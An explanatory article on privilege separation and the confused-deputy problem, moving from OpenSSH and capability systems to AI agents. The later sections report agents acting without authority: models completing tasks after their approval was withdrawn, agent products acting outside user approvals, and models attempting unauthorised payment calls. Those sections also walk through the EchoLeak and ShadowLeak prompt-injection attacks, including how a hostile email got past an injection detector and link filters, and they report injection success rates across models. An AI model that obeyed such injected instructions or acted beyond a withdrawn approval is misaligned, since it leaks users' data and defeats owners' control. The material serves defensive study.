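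OpenSSH has used privilege separation by default since 2002. In 2017 OpenSSH made it mandatory by withdrawing the setting that could turn it off.

### How a hijacked child could mislead the monitor

Provos and colleagues warned that an attacker in the child would look for mistakes in how the monitor handles requests. Blue Frost Security's *OpenSSH PAM Privilege Separation Vulnerabilities* (2015) describes two such mistakes. Both concern PAM, a framework that lets administrators choose how a system checks logins.

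The more serious flaw let an attacker log in as root with an ordinary user's password. Suppose the attacker has taken over the child and knows the password of an account called guest.

1. The child asks whether the name root is valid. The monitor stores the name and root's account record.
2. The child starts a PAM login and sends the name guest. The monitor replaces the stored name but keeps root's account record.
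3. The attacker supplies guest's password, and PAM accepts it.
4. The monitor uses the stored account record to log the attacker in, and that record is root's.

The monitor should have used the user name it had already stored, but it accepted the name from the child a second time. The child never escaped its restrictions, and the table allowed every request it made. An uncompromised child always sends the same name both times, so ordinary use would not have revealed the problem.

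The other flaw depended on the order of requests. One request ends a PAM login and frees the memory that the monitor used for it. A hijacked child could send this request early and then send others that still used the freed memory. Blue Frost Security considered whether an attacker could use this to make the monitor consult the child instead of PAM, which would allow logins without a password. The request table prevented this. Among the PAM requests, only the one that ends the login can report success, and the child can send it only once, so an attacker who had sent it to free the memory could not send it again to log in. Blue Frost Security found no other useful way to exploit the flaw, so rules written without this bug in mind had probably made it harmless.

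Both mistakes had been in the monitor for twelve years. Their discoverer, Moritz Jodeit, traced them to PAM code that OpenSSH had adopted in 2003, as quoted in Solar Designer's mailing-list message *CVE request* (2015). Turning off the login methods involved would not fully block the attack. When Solar Designer asked about this, Jodeit replied that the child could send every PAM request as long as PAM itself was on, which was at least enough to trigger the memory flaw.

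The monitor therefore let the child make requests that no legitimate login on that server would use. In *CVE request*, Miller (2016) announced changes that made the monitor enforce the expected order of requests more strictly. From release 7.4, the monitor also refused requests for authentication methods that the administrator had turned off.

### A flaw in the code that kept root

An attacker had to take over the child process before exploiting the PAM flaws. The attack in *regreSSHion* (2024), an advisory from the security company Qualys, did not require this because the flaw was in code that still ran as root.

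By default, sshd gives a client 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the kernel interrupts the process and runs a routine called a signal handler. In the affected versions, this routine wrote a log message using functions that are unsafe to call during an interruption, because the process may have been halfway through changing its memory. An attacker who timed the interruption well could use the inconsistent memory to run code as root.

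The attacker could influence the monitor's memory through an ordinary login request, even when the child was working correctly. When a client offers a public key, the child reads it and passes it to the monitor, which runs as root and has to read the key again to decide whether to accept it.

Qualys demonstrated the attack on a 32-bit Linux system, where it took about 10,000 attempts and six to eight hours on average. In the notes for release 9.8, OpenSSH (2024) said that an attack on 64-bit systems was possible but that nobody had demonstrated one. The developers had fixed the same bug after a report in 2006 but reintroduced it in 2020, when they accidentally removed a safeguard while revising the logging code.

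Solar Designer (2024), in *RCE in OpenSSH's server, on glibc-based Linux systems*, reported a timing flaw similar to regreSSHion, but in the unprivileged child and caused by a change in Red Hat's version of OpenSSH. A successful attack would give the attacker only the child's few privileges, though nobody had tried one. Red Hat rates this flaw Moderate (*CVE-2024-6409*) and regreSSHion Important (*CVE-2024-6387*). Restricting the child thus reduces the damage from bugs in the child but not from bugs in the monitor.

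The fix for regreSSHion moved the unsafe work out of the signal handler and into the listener, the process that waits for new connections, which can do the work at a safe moment. A later change reduced the key-reading code that strangers can reach. Since release 10.5, the server has checked whether it allows a key's type before reading the key, as Christopher Rohlf of Anthropic had suggested (OpenSSH, 2026).

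### Splitting the server into separate programs

Until 2024 the listener, the monitor and the child all ran the same program. The child began as a copy of the monitor, including the contents of its memory, and changing the child's IDs does not erase what it inherited. Release 7.4 had already fixed a theoretical leak of parts of the server's private key into the child's memory, although the developers had not seen this happen with keys of normal size.

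OpenSSH 9.8, which fixed regreSSHion, also began to divide the server into separate programs. The listener became a much smaller program that no longer needs to support the SSH protocol, and a new program, sshd-session, took over each connection. *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (Miller, 2024) describes the remaining steps. The processes before and after login would each get their own program, and a separate helper would handle PAM for the monitor. Once these steps were complete, no process would inherit another's memory, and the processes would share very little code.

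In release 10.0, OpenSSH (2025) moved the authentication code into a program called sshd-auth. This program shares no memory with the code that handles the rest of the connection, and the system unloads it after login.

On Linux, the server can use a filter to limit the system calls that the child can make. Before release 10.4, if Linux failed to turn the filter on, the server recorded the error and carried on without it. Since release 10.4, the server stops instead, much as sendmail refuses to run when its privilege drop fails.

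These restrictions do not help if the monitor authenticates the wrong person. In November 2026, *OpenSSH Rushes Patches for 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass* (Arghire, 2026) reported that some accounts accepted any password between 257 and 1,024 characters long. The problem affected Linux systems that use the musl C library without PAM. Miller's announcement, reproduced in *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026), places the root cause outside OpenSSH. The developers released a workaround one day after learning of the problem, because AI agents had recently rediscovered other bugs within hours. The server accepts the false password and starts a new process with the account's privileges, as it would for the real user, so an attacker does not need to take over the child or corrupt any state.

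## The confused deputy, from a compiler to an email assistant

Privilege separation limits what an attacker gains by taking over a process. It helps less when the attacker misleads the privileged process instead, as in the PAM flaw, where OpenSSH's monitor checked the guest account's password and then logged the attacker in as root. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. It is a deputy because it acts for someone else while holding authority of its own. It can do damage with a privilege that it needs and holds at the right time, so holding the privilege for less time may not prevent the damage.

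### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and saved them in a file in SYSX. So that it could write this file, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing records.

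1. A user who had learned the name of the billing file ran the compiler and gave that name as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records and destroyed them.

The compiler still needed its licence in that same run to save the statistics, and nobody had stolen a privilege or injected any code. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) retell the story in *Capability Myths Demolished* with a compiler that has to write to the billing file itself. In their view, the compiler was entitled to its access, and the fault was that it used that access for the wrong purpose.

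The licence Tymshare gave the compiler was broader than the job required. A licence to write only to the statistics file would have protected the billing records. But a user could still have named the statistics file as the output file, and Hardy points out that this file needs protection too. Least privilege would have reduced the damage, but the compiler could still have used its own permission to overwrite a file that the user had no right to change.

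Hardy also considers having the compiler check the name. It could refuse files outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file in the directory. The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became dangerous only when Tymshare added the licence. To notice the danger, somebody would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote to a file.

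### Switching authority before each operation

Tymshare's remedy was a new system call that let a program "switch hats". The compiler could now select its user's authority to open the debugging file, then its own licence to open the statistics file. A user who named the billing file would get an error, because the user had no right to write to it. This is a temporary drop in privilege, as when a setuid program takes on its caller's identity to open a file. It is enough here because the attacker supplies only a file name.

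So holding the licence for shorter periods fixes the original bug, but Hardy still found the remedy inadequate. Some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the new call did not obviously extend to the system's other kinds of authority besides file access. The rules for opening a file were already so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them. New permissions created security holes in programs that had been safe, and new restrictions broke programs that people relied on.

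The switch also works only if the program can determine whose authority to use for each name. Suppose a service copies a report from Alice's directory to Bob's and records the copy in its own log. Before each operation, it has to choose correctly among Alice's authority, Bob's and its own. If the request came through another program, the file names arrive as plain text, and the service may have no way to tell who chose them.

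*ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, argues that access control lists, which record who may use each resource, cannot make correct access decisions once more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. One attack it traces to this flaw is cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank. The browser automatically attaches the visitor's login, so the bank cannot tell that the hostile page composed the request. Logging out promptly gives the attacker less time, but it doesn't protect a visitor who is using the bank's site when the attack happens.

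### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy's preferred solution is to replace file names with capabilities, which combine a file's name with permission to use it. The compiler would start with a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass it a capability for the output file. The compiler would write the statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with the user's. A user who cannot write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler. The compiler therefore wouldn't have to inspect file names or switch authority.

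Ordinary Unix can do something similar. When a user ends a command with "> debug.txt", the shell (the program that reads typed commands) opens that file with the user's rights and gives the new program a file descriptor for it, so the program never handles the file's name. OpenSSH's monitor passes terminals to its child in the same way.

Miller and colleagues attribute the benefit to two properties. First, whoever names a resource also supplies the permission to use it. Second, a program must choose which of its permissions to use each time, so the operating system never searches through all of them for one that allows the request. They concede that neither property makes confusion impossible. A program that tries each of its permissions until one works can still use the wrong one on someone else's behalf.

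### Who hands out the capabilities

A common objection is that capabilities only move the problem, because somebody still has to decide which ones to hand out. It came up in *Is this a confused deputy?*, a mailing-list discussion that Karp (2025) started. In Karp's example, Alice keeps one file for each letter of the alphabet and adds every new word to the files for the letters it contains. Bob runs a service that tells Alice which files to update. If Bob is malicious, he can name any file that Alice can write, and she will overwrite it.

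Karp proposed that Alice give Bob capabilities for the right files, so that he could designate only those files. Another participant, Mike Stay, replied that a capability for a file doesn't ensure that the file's contents will be correct. Alice would need capabilities that also checked whether a word belonged in the file, and they would not help if she forgot to include that check when issuing them. Karp answered that the aim was to stop Bob from making Alice write to a file against her wishes, not to guarantee correct results.

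The compiler example is a better reply to the objection. There, the decision moves to the user or the user's shell. That move is useful in itself, because neither has authority over the billing file, so neither can make the dangerous choice. The objection becomes strong again when the issuer has broad authority and decides what to grant based on text that someone else wrote.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved a further limit of capabilities in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Roughly, they count it as an attack when someone influences the final contents of a protected location and could not have written those contents there directly. Capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, in which the attacker chooses the location. They don't stop an attack in which the deputy already holds the right capability and the attacker chooses only the value,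 such as when a web server copies hostile text into a database. They also don't stop an attacker from influencing which of two harmless-looking values the deputy writes.

Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities prevent every such attack, but these require that privileged code never hold a capability for anything the attacker would want to change. They acknowledge that this rules out almost all practical programs. They propose instead to track where each value comes from and keep tainted values out of protected locations. This also needs exceptions, because a customer of the compiler may legitimately change the bill by submitting a longer program.

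The bill-paying assistant has this second weakness, because the attacker's email supplies only the account number. An agent also tends to hold authority for several unrelated purposes during one long job. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) notes that capabilities solve the classical problem for a single call, but that a program carrying out many steps can mix authorities meant for different purposes. The paper treats a later step as invalid if that step uses a privilege outside the set that came with the original request. This rule would stop a request to summarize an email from leading to a payment, but it would not stop a bill payment from going to the wrong account.

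### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found a confused deputy in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack, which has the identifier CVE-2025-32711:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains instructions.
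2. Later the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material, and the email is among the results.
3. The model follows the instructions and picks out the most sensitive information in its context.
4. It puts an image in its answer and includes the information in the image's web address.
5. The employee's software fetches the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

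The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past an injection detector, a filter that removed outside links and a rule that limited where images could come from. Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program and the language model to a setuid program, which the unprivileged program uses to reach files it could not open itself.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and announced it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

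Copilot could not send email on its own, so there was no sending tool to take away. The data left through an image displayed in Copilot's answer, where images are normally allowed. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) makes this precise by comparing a simplified model of Copilot with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in an email. The reference agent could also take any action the attack causes, because an honest email could happen to contain an image with the same address. But under attack, the address Copilot requests depends on the user's private data, while the reference agent, given the same email, requests the same address whatever the data. A monitor that checked only the kind of request Copilot made would therefore treat the attack as an ordinary image request.

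Letting Copilot read the employee's files only while it answered a question would not have prevented the leak. The email does nothing until the employee asks a question, and Copilot needs the files then. Turning images off while the model reads and back on for the answer would not have prevented it either, because the leak happens when the answer appears.

A fence on image fetching would have worked in Dongol's model, though it would also have blocked the images in legitimate emails. In practice the fence would also have to cover links, since Ravia's team had an earlier version of the attack that needed the employee to click on one. The fence is effective because the session does not regain the privilege after reading untrusted content, however briefly it held the privilege before.

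The fence would block more legitimate work in a similar case, ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions to collect sensitive data from the inbox and visit a web address that included the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the request came from the service's own computers, so an employer watching its staff's machines might see nothing. The agent was meant to combine email with web research, so a fence that blocked browsing after the first email would prevent much of its work. A temporary drop would have to restore web access while the email was still in the context. The vendor fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users.

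### An audit of agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's tool calls to ordinary code. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether three frameworks guard against confused deputies by default: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The "capability gates" are settings that control which tools a model can call, not capabilities in Hardy's sense. Mellafe Zuvic contrasts them with checking each call, including the account, amount or address that the model has filled in.

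The audit covered specific versions of the public source code. All three frameworks let a developer limit which tools an agent can use, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised. Some checked the format of an account number, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. Stripe's toolkit can restrict the kinds of action and the access key, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks or require human approval, and Stripe's servers may do further checks that the audit could not cover.

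To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated shop with LangChain and gave the framework a fixed tool call that changed the shop's payout account to the attacker's, which LangChain carried out. Mellafe Zuvic also wrote a monitor, ScopeGate, that checks calls before they run, and it blocked the same call. ScopeGate refuses any tool that is not on a list, any restricted value that the operator has not approved and any payment above a ceiling. For some tools, it also requires a key that guards against repeating an action. The operator writes these rules in advance, and no output from the model may affect them. Otherwise, an injection that changed the payee could also add that payee to the approved list.

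A separate test measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call after reading an injection that presented the call as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for the 15 flagship models, with wide variation within each group. These rates count attempts in a test environment rather than actual thefts. Wording greatly affected the results for some models. A crude injection succeeded against Mistral Large in 2.7% of trials, while one tied to the task succeeded in 45.9%. Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, instead attempted fewer unauthorised calls under the task-related wording in Spanish.

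| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attempts to get around the rules | None succeeded |
| An attacking model that saw each reason for refusal, over 40 rounds | 29 unauthorised calls, all refused |
| Latam-GPT as a payment agent, 10 trials | 10 unauthorised payout attempts, all refused |
| 10 legitimate calls by two other models | None refused |

Forty rounds and ten legitimate calls are small samples, and the same person wrote the monitor and the prepared attacks. One of the attacks did expose a bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which had accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. The result also depends on the operator knowing the right accounts in advance. A payment to a legitimate new supplier would fail the check, and an injection can still cause a listed supplier to be paid twice, as Dongol notes of payee lists.

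### A privilege that lasts for one call

The attack on the simulated shop takes a single call, so it could succeed even under the shortest useful grant. Suppose the shop's owner had asked the agent to update the payout account, and the system had enabled that tool for one call and then permanently removed it. The attacker's call would have used up the grant, and the money would have gone to the attacker. Limiting when a tool is available can prevent extra payments before or after the one the user wanted, but it cannot ensure that this payment goes to the right account. ScopeGate blocked the call even though the tool was available throughout, because it compared the account with a list that the attacker could not influence.

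Another remedy is to give the privilege to a different agent from the one that reads the hostile text. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) tested this with coding agents. The paper regards such an agent as a confused deputy because the surrounding software has the user's privileges while the model chooses the names of the files and commands. In the paper's system, CapScope, one agent runs the tests and another edits the code, and trusted software keeps a separate list of permissions for each. If the test results contain hostile instructions to change the source code, the agent that reads them has no permission to do so.

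Bouras and colleagues gave the agents five small programs to repair and hid injections in five kinds of places, such as comments and test results. They ran each combination of program and place three times, for a total of 75 runs per arrangement of permissions.

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
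| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The shared policy applies least privilege to the task as a whole, but it still let 33 attacks through because an agent that only needed to run tests could also edit code. CapScope stopped most of these attacks without reducing the number of programs repaired. It took more than twice as long as the unrestricted agents, partly because the model often repeated refused calls. The experiment used one inexpensive model, so the exact rates may not carry over to others.

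All three attacks that succeeded under CapScope came through a project instruction file that the coordinating agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues write that such attacks can get through if a permission is broader than the subtask needs, or if the injected text influences the subtask that the coordinating agent writes, and with it the permissions that the next agent receives. In the second case the old objection to capabilities holds, because the agent that helps decide which permissions to grant has already read the attacker's text.

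## Capabilities that can be revoked

In Hardy's preferred fix for the compiler, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. The user may want to revoke that capability once the compiler has finished, but capability systems offer no obvious way to do this, and some researchers concluded that it was impossible. The same problem arises with AI agents, for example when a coding agent gets write access to a file for one step of a task and still has it many steps later.

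### Why a capability is hard to take back

Suppose Alice keeps a ledger and gives Bob's program a capability to write to it. The program can copy the capability, store the copies anywhere and pass them to other programs. If the ledger used an access control list, Alice could remove Bob's name from it, but capabilities have no such list, and she may not know who has a copy.

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, considers several ways to take a capability back and finds problems with each:

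- Alice can send Bob a weaker capability, but his program can keep the old one too.
- She can search the program's memory and delete every copy. She needs control over the program to do this, has to stop it during the search, and still misses any copies it has passed on.
- The system can forbid copying. But programs pass capabilities to each other by copying them, so a capability that nobody can copy is almost useless.
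- If Alice owns the ledger, she can have the system change its internal identifier. This disables every existing capability for the ledger, including those of people she still trusts.

### Redell's intermediary

Redell's solution is that Alice never gives Bob a capability for the ledger itself. She gives him a capability for an intermediary, which forwards his requests to the ledger until she switches it off. In a modern programming language this takes a few lines:

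```
def make_revocable(target):

    def forward(request):
        if target is None:
            return "refused"
        return target(request)

    def revoke():
        nonlocal target
        target = None

    return forward, revoke
```

Alice calls this function with her own capability for the ledger and gets two new capabilities, `forward` and `revoke`. She gives `forward` to Bob and keeps `revoke`.

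| Step | What happens | What `target` holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Alice calls `make_revocable(ledger)` and gives Bob `forward` | The ledger | Bob can reach the ledger |
| Use | Bob calls `forward` with a new entry | The ledger | The ledger records the entry |
| Revocation | Alice calls `revoke()` | Nothing | The connection is gone |
| Failed reuse | Bob calls `forward` with another entry | Nothing | "refused" |

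Bob and anyone he gave `forward` to still have it, but it no longer gives access to the ledger, so Alice doesn't have to find the copies. She can also make a separate intermediary for each person, so that she can cut off Bob without affecting the others. If Bob wants to lend his access to Dave, he can put `forward` behind an intermediary of his own. Dave's requests then pass through both intermediaries, and either Alice or Bob can stop them.

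The scheme works only if Bob cannot take the ledger's capability out of the intermediary. In Redell's version the operating system ensures this. The intermediary is not a running program but a tiny piece of memory, called a link segment, that holds one capability. Alice grants access in five steps:

1. She creates a link segment.
2. She converts her capability for the segment into an "indirect" capability.
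3. She copies her own capability for the ledger into the segment.
4. She removes any privileges from that copy that Bob should not have.
5. She gives Bob the indirect capability.

When Bob uses the indirect capability, the system follows it to the segment and applies the capability stored there, which Bob cannot read or copy. Alice can repeat step 4 at any time, for example to remove Bob's write permission but keep his read permission.

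An ordinary program could act as the intermediary without any change to the operating system. Redell calls such a program a caretaker and objects to it mainly because every memory access would require a call to another program. Link segments avoid that call but need a small change to the system. They also allow a careless user to link segments in a circle, which would send the system into an endless loop. Redell therefore proposes building revocation into the system's basic handling of capabilities.

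A program can use this design to lend another program a capability for a single call. The caller can mark each capability it passes as revocable, and the system revokes the marked ones when the called program returns. The caller would normally leave capabilities unmarked when it calls a trusted system service, to save time.

Redell also considers adding an "unrevoke" operation, which would restore privileges to capabilities that people already hold. Alice could then suspend Bob's access temporarily and resume it later without giving him a new capability. The design would have to prevent Bob from calling unrevoke himself, so that only Alice could reverse the revocation. Without unrevoke, Bob's old capability never works again, although Alice can still give him a new one.

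### The claim that capabilities cannot be revoked

Almost thirty years later, Miller and colleagues were still arguing against what they call the Irrevocability Myth. They quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell that described revoking capabilities as infeasible.

The claim is partly true, because once Bob has a capability, nobody else can remove it. After Alice calls `revoke`, Bob's capability for the intermediary is still valid, but it no longer gives him access to the ledger.

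Miller and colleagues suspect that the myth comes from thinking of capabilities as keys. A key opens a door, but a door cannot hold or use keys. If capabilities worked like that, nothing could stand between Bob and the ledger to pass on his requests, and revocation would be impossible. In most actual capability systems, however, a capability can refer to a program that holds capabilities of its own, and Alice can use such a program as the intermediary.

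Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, find a similar gap in the supposed proofs that capability systems cannot revoke access. Those proofs assume that access can be controlled only by changing which program holds which capability. They leave out how a program responds to requests, so they do not account for an intermediary that controls access by refusing them.

Jerry Leichter disputed this defence on a cryptography mailing list in 2015, complaining that Miller and colleagues answered criticisms of capabilities by extending the capability model. Peter Gutmann also objected, writing that they had chosen their examples carefully and that their theoretical solutions might not work in practice.

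Leichter's complaint applies to link segments, which require a change to the operating system, but not to the code above, which needs only ordinary functions. As for Gutmann's complaint, Miller and colleagues report that an existing system, CAP-III, implemented Redell's method, and that two others, KeyKOS and EROS, avoid most of the overhead by storing where a chain of intermediaries leads. Revocation is therefore feasible, but Alice has to plan for it, because if she gives Bob a direct capability for the ledger, she cannot add an intermediary later.

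### What revocation leaves behind

Redell notes that revocation cannot undo what the holder has already done with a capability. Bob's program keeps any copy it has made of the ledger, and any entries it has changed stay changed. If an earlier request to the ledger returned a direct capability for one of its pages, that capability also survives the revocation, because it bypasses the intermediary.

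When an AI agent reads a file, a copy goes into its context. Revoking the bill-paying assistant's access to a mailbox therefore stops it from fetching more mail, but does not remove any instructions in the email it has already read, such as those in Monday's newsletter.

A request may also be under way when the revocation takes effect. Redell describes the problem with two programs that use a shared object:

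1. Bob asks a service to change the object.
2. The service checks that Bob has permission.
3. Alice revokes the permission and reads the object, which has not changed yet.
4. The service makes the change.
5. Alice reads the object again and finds that it changed after she revoked Bob's permission.

Redell's remedy is for the service to lock the object before checking the permission and keep it locked until the change is complete. Alice's first reading then has to wait for the change. The change may still happen just after the revocation, but Alice cannot distinguish this from a change that Bob completed just before the revocation.

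### Lingering authority in coding agents

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies revocable capabilities to coding agents. These agents often have broad access to a project for a whole task, even if they need a particular file for only one step. The paper defines lingering authority as a temporary capability that the agent keeps after the part of the task that justified it has ended. The agent may have no reason to use the capability again, but an injection it reads later can give it one.

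Santos-Grueiro's remedy is PORTICO, a monitor that sits between the model and its tools. PORTICO follows a contract written before the task begins. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it can request, which events end each grant and what it can never do.

In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout to a program. This involves changing src/api.py and then src/serialization.py, which belongs to another part of the program. The agent starts with access to the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test. It can request access to the serialization file. The contract forbids it from reading some packaging notes or using the network.

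| Step | What the agent does | How PORTICO responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses, because the contract forbids it |
| 2 | Requests access to the serialization file | Grants it from the agent's next turn |
| 3 | Reads and edits the file | Allows both |
| 4 | Runs the tests, which pass | Withdraws the grant |
| 5 | Tries to use the serialization file again | Refuses, because the grant has ended |

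The grant in step 2 gives the agent numbered handles, which work like Bob's `forward`, but does not read or change the file. The handle g0001:r1 lets the agent read and write the serialization file, while g0001:r2 lets it only read that file's tests. The agent must include a valid handle in any tool call that uses a file. PORTICO keeps its own record of which task, file and kind of action each handle covers, and whether the grant is still open.

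When the tests pass, PORTICO marks the grant as closed and removes its handles from the options it shows the agent. The agent can still copy g0001:r1 from earlier in its context and use it in a call. If it does, PORTICO looks up the handle, finds that the grant has closed and refuses the call before anything happens to the file.

### Why the agent's words cannot reopen a grant

An agent may say that it has finished a step or that it needs a file again, and an injection can make it say either falsely. PORTICO records such statements but does not act on them. A formal request for access only selects a rule already in the contract, and PORTICO then checks that rule against its own record of how far the task has progressed.

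Only a trusted event can close a grant in PORTICO. This may be the result of a test that PORTICO started, a message from the software that manages the workflow, or a decision by a logged-in person. The agent can then regain the same access only after another trusted event, such as human approval or the start of a new phase of the task. PORTICO's revocation is therefore a temporary privilege drop that a party outside the agent controls.

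The agent can still influence some of these events. Tests pass only if the code works, so a hijacked agent could prolong its access by leaving the code broken. The contract in the example limits this by also closing the grant when the subtask or phase ends. But while the grant is open, a hijacked agent can write anything to the serialization file.

### How well PORTICO works

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with an otherwise identical system that never withdraws a grant. In ten runs, both completed the task. The agent then tried to reread a file after its temporary access should have ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the system without revocation allowed all ten.

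A separate test replayed six fixed sequences of tool calls, without a live model. Each sequence used a handle properly and then tried to write through it again after the grant should have ended. PORTICO carried out none of the forbidden writes, and the other system carried out all six. The result was the same in six cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, which read an instruction to reuse the old handle. Two of those cases involved writing files, two the project's version history, and two sending data over a simulated network.

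These tests are small, and some of the runs repeat the same task. Their outcome follows almost directly from the design, since only one of the two systems cancels the handles. They confirm that PORTICO's revocation works, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse lingering authority. The ten rereads were fairly harmless, because the model had already read the file once.

Removing old handles from the agent's options seems to matter less than checking each call. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that showed the agent a much broader range of actions but applied the same checks. Neither version carried out a forbidden action. The broader version refused more attempts than PORTICO in one group of tasks (84 versus 67) but fewer in another (39 versus 48).

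The larger tests show why an agent needs a way to gain more access during a task. With only their initial permissions, agents succeeded in 21% of attempts at 37 small coding tasks. When they could request more permissions, they succeeded in 87%. With a fixed list of permitted actions, they succeeded in 97%, but in about 8% of those attempts they went outside the task's limits.

Revoking capabilities can also leave work unfinished. In 42 combinations of task and model on real software projects, the system that never revoked capabilities completed every task, while PORTICO completed 31. Some contracts ended a grant before the agent had finished with it, some provided no trusted way to restore it, and sometimes the agent did not ask for it again. PORTICO carried out no forbidden action in any of the 42 combinations.

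All these results depend on the contract being correct. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the packaging notes to the files the agent could request, PORTICO let the agent read them. In the larger tests, Santos-Grueiro counted violations against the same contract that PORTICO enforced, so a count of zero means that PORTICO followed the contract but would not reveal an error in it. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts took to write or whether different authors would agree on them. PORTICO also cannot protect a file the agent can reach without going through it.

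### Checking authority when an action takes effect

PORTICO handles one request at a time in these tests. If it handled several at once, a grant could close after PORTICO had approved a call but before the call took effect, which is the problem Redell described in 1974. To prevent this, PORTICO would have to check the handle again immediately before the call takes effect.

The gap is often much longer when a person gives the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has approval to install a new version of some software. While the agent prepares the installation, the owner withdraws the approval. The software has not changed, so a service that checks only for the right version will still install it.

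Santos-Grueiro's proposal is commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change permanent must check the authority for it in the same indivisible step as the change, so that nothing can come between them. The check has five parts, which would apply to the bill-paying assistant as follows:

| Part | What the service checks | Example for a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is still in force and covers this exact action | The user has not withdrawn approval to pay Harlow Paper £1,240 |
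| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The invoice has not changed since the user approved it |
| Dependencies | Any earlier steps that the approval requires are complete | A second person has signed off the invoice |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The amount and account number are the same |
| Eligibility | This part of the work may still go ahead | The user has not cancelled the task |

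All five parts must belong to the same approval. Suppose the user approves version 7 of an invoice, then approves version 8 when the supplier sends it. The user later withdraws the approval for version 8 but forgets that the one for version 7 is still in force. A service that checked each part separately could find that the version 7 approval is in force and that version 8 is the current invoice, and then pay version 8 even though no approval in force covers it. Under commit-time authorization, the service refuses to pay because neither approval passes every part of the check. The payment could go ahead if the user had given another complete approval for version 8.

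Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security flaws, all since fixed, in which Cursor, OpenClaw or Claude Code acted outside an approval. In five cases, something changed after the approval, so a check at approval time could not have detected it. For instance, OpenClaw could run a script that somebody had rewritten since the user approved it.

In the other twelve cases, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover. Cursor, for example, showed the user a command without some of its arguments and then ran it with them. To catch such a mismatch, the product has to compare the approval with the action it is about to take. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so this set of flaws does not show how common the problem is across agent products.

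Rechecking an approval just before acting helps but still leaves a gap between the check and the action. In one experiment, Santos-Grueiro ran an approval service and a ticket service separately and had an agent update a ticket. If the approval was already gone when the agent's software rechecked it, the software stopped. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just after the recheck, the update went through without authority in all 15 runs.

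Two separate services cannot easily check an approval and make a change in one step. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation, a permission that works once, for one exact action, and expires soon. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step that updates the ticket. In all 15 runs, approval was withdrawn before the reservation was issued, and the method stopped the unauthorized update. If approval is withdrawn afterwards, the reservation remains usable until it expires. Immediate revocation would require the two services to coordinate the change or be able to cancel reservations.

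### Whether agents notice that an approval has gone

Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would stop by themselves when they lost their authority. In each of 18 tasks, the agent was told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Santos-Grueiro then withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions during the task, and notified the agent in only some runs. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

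| Model | Without notice | With notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
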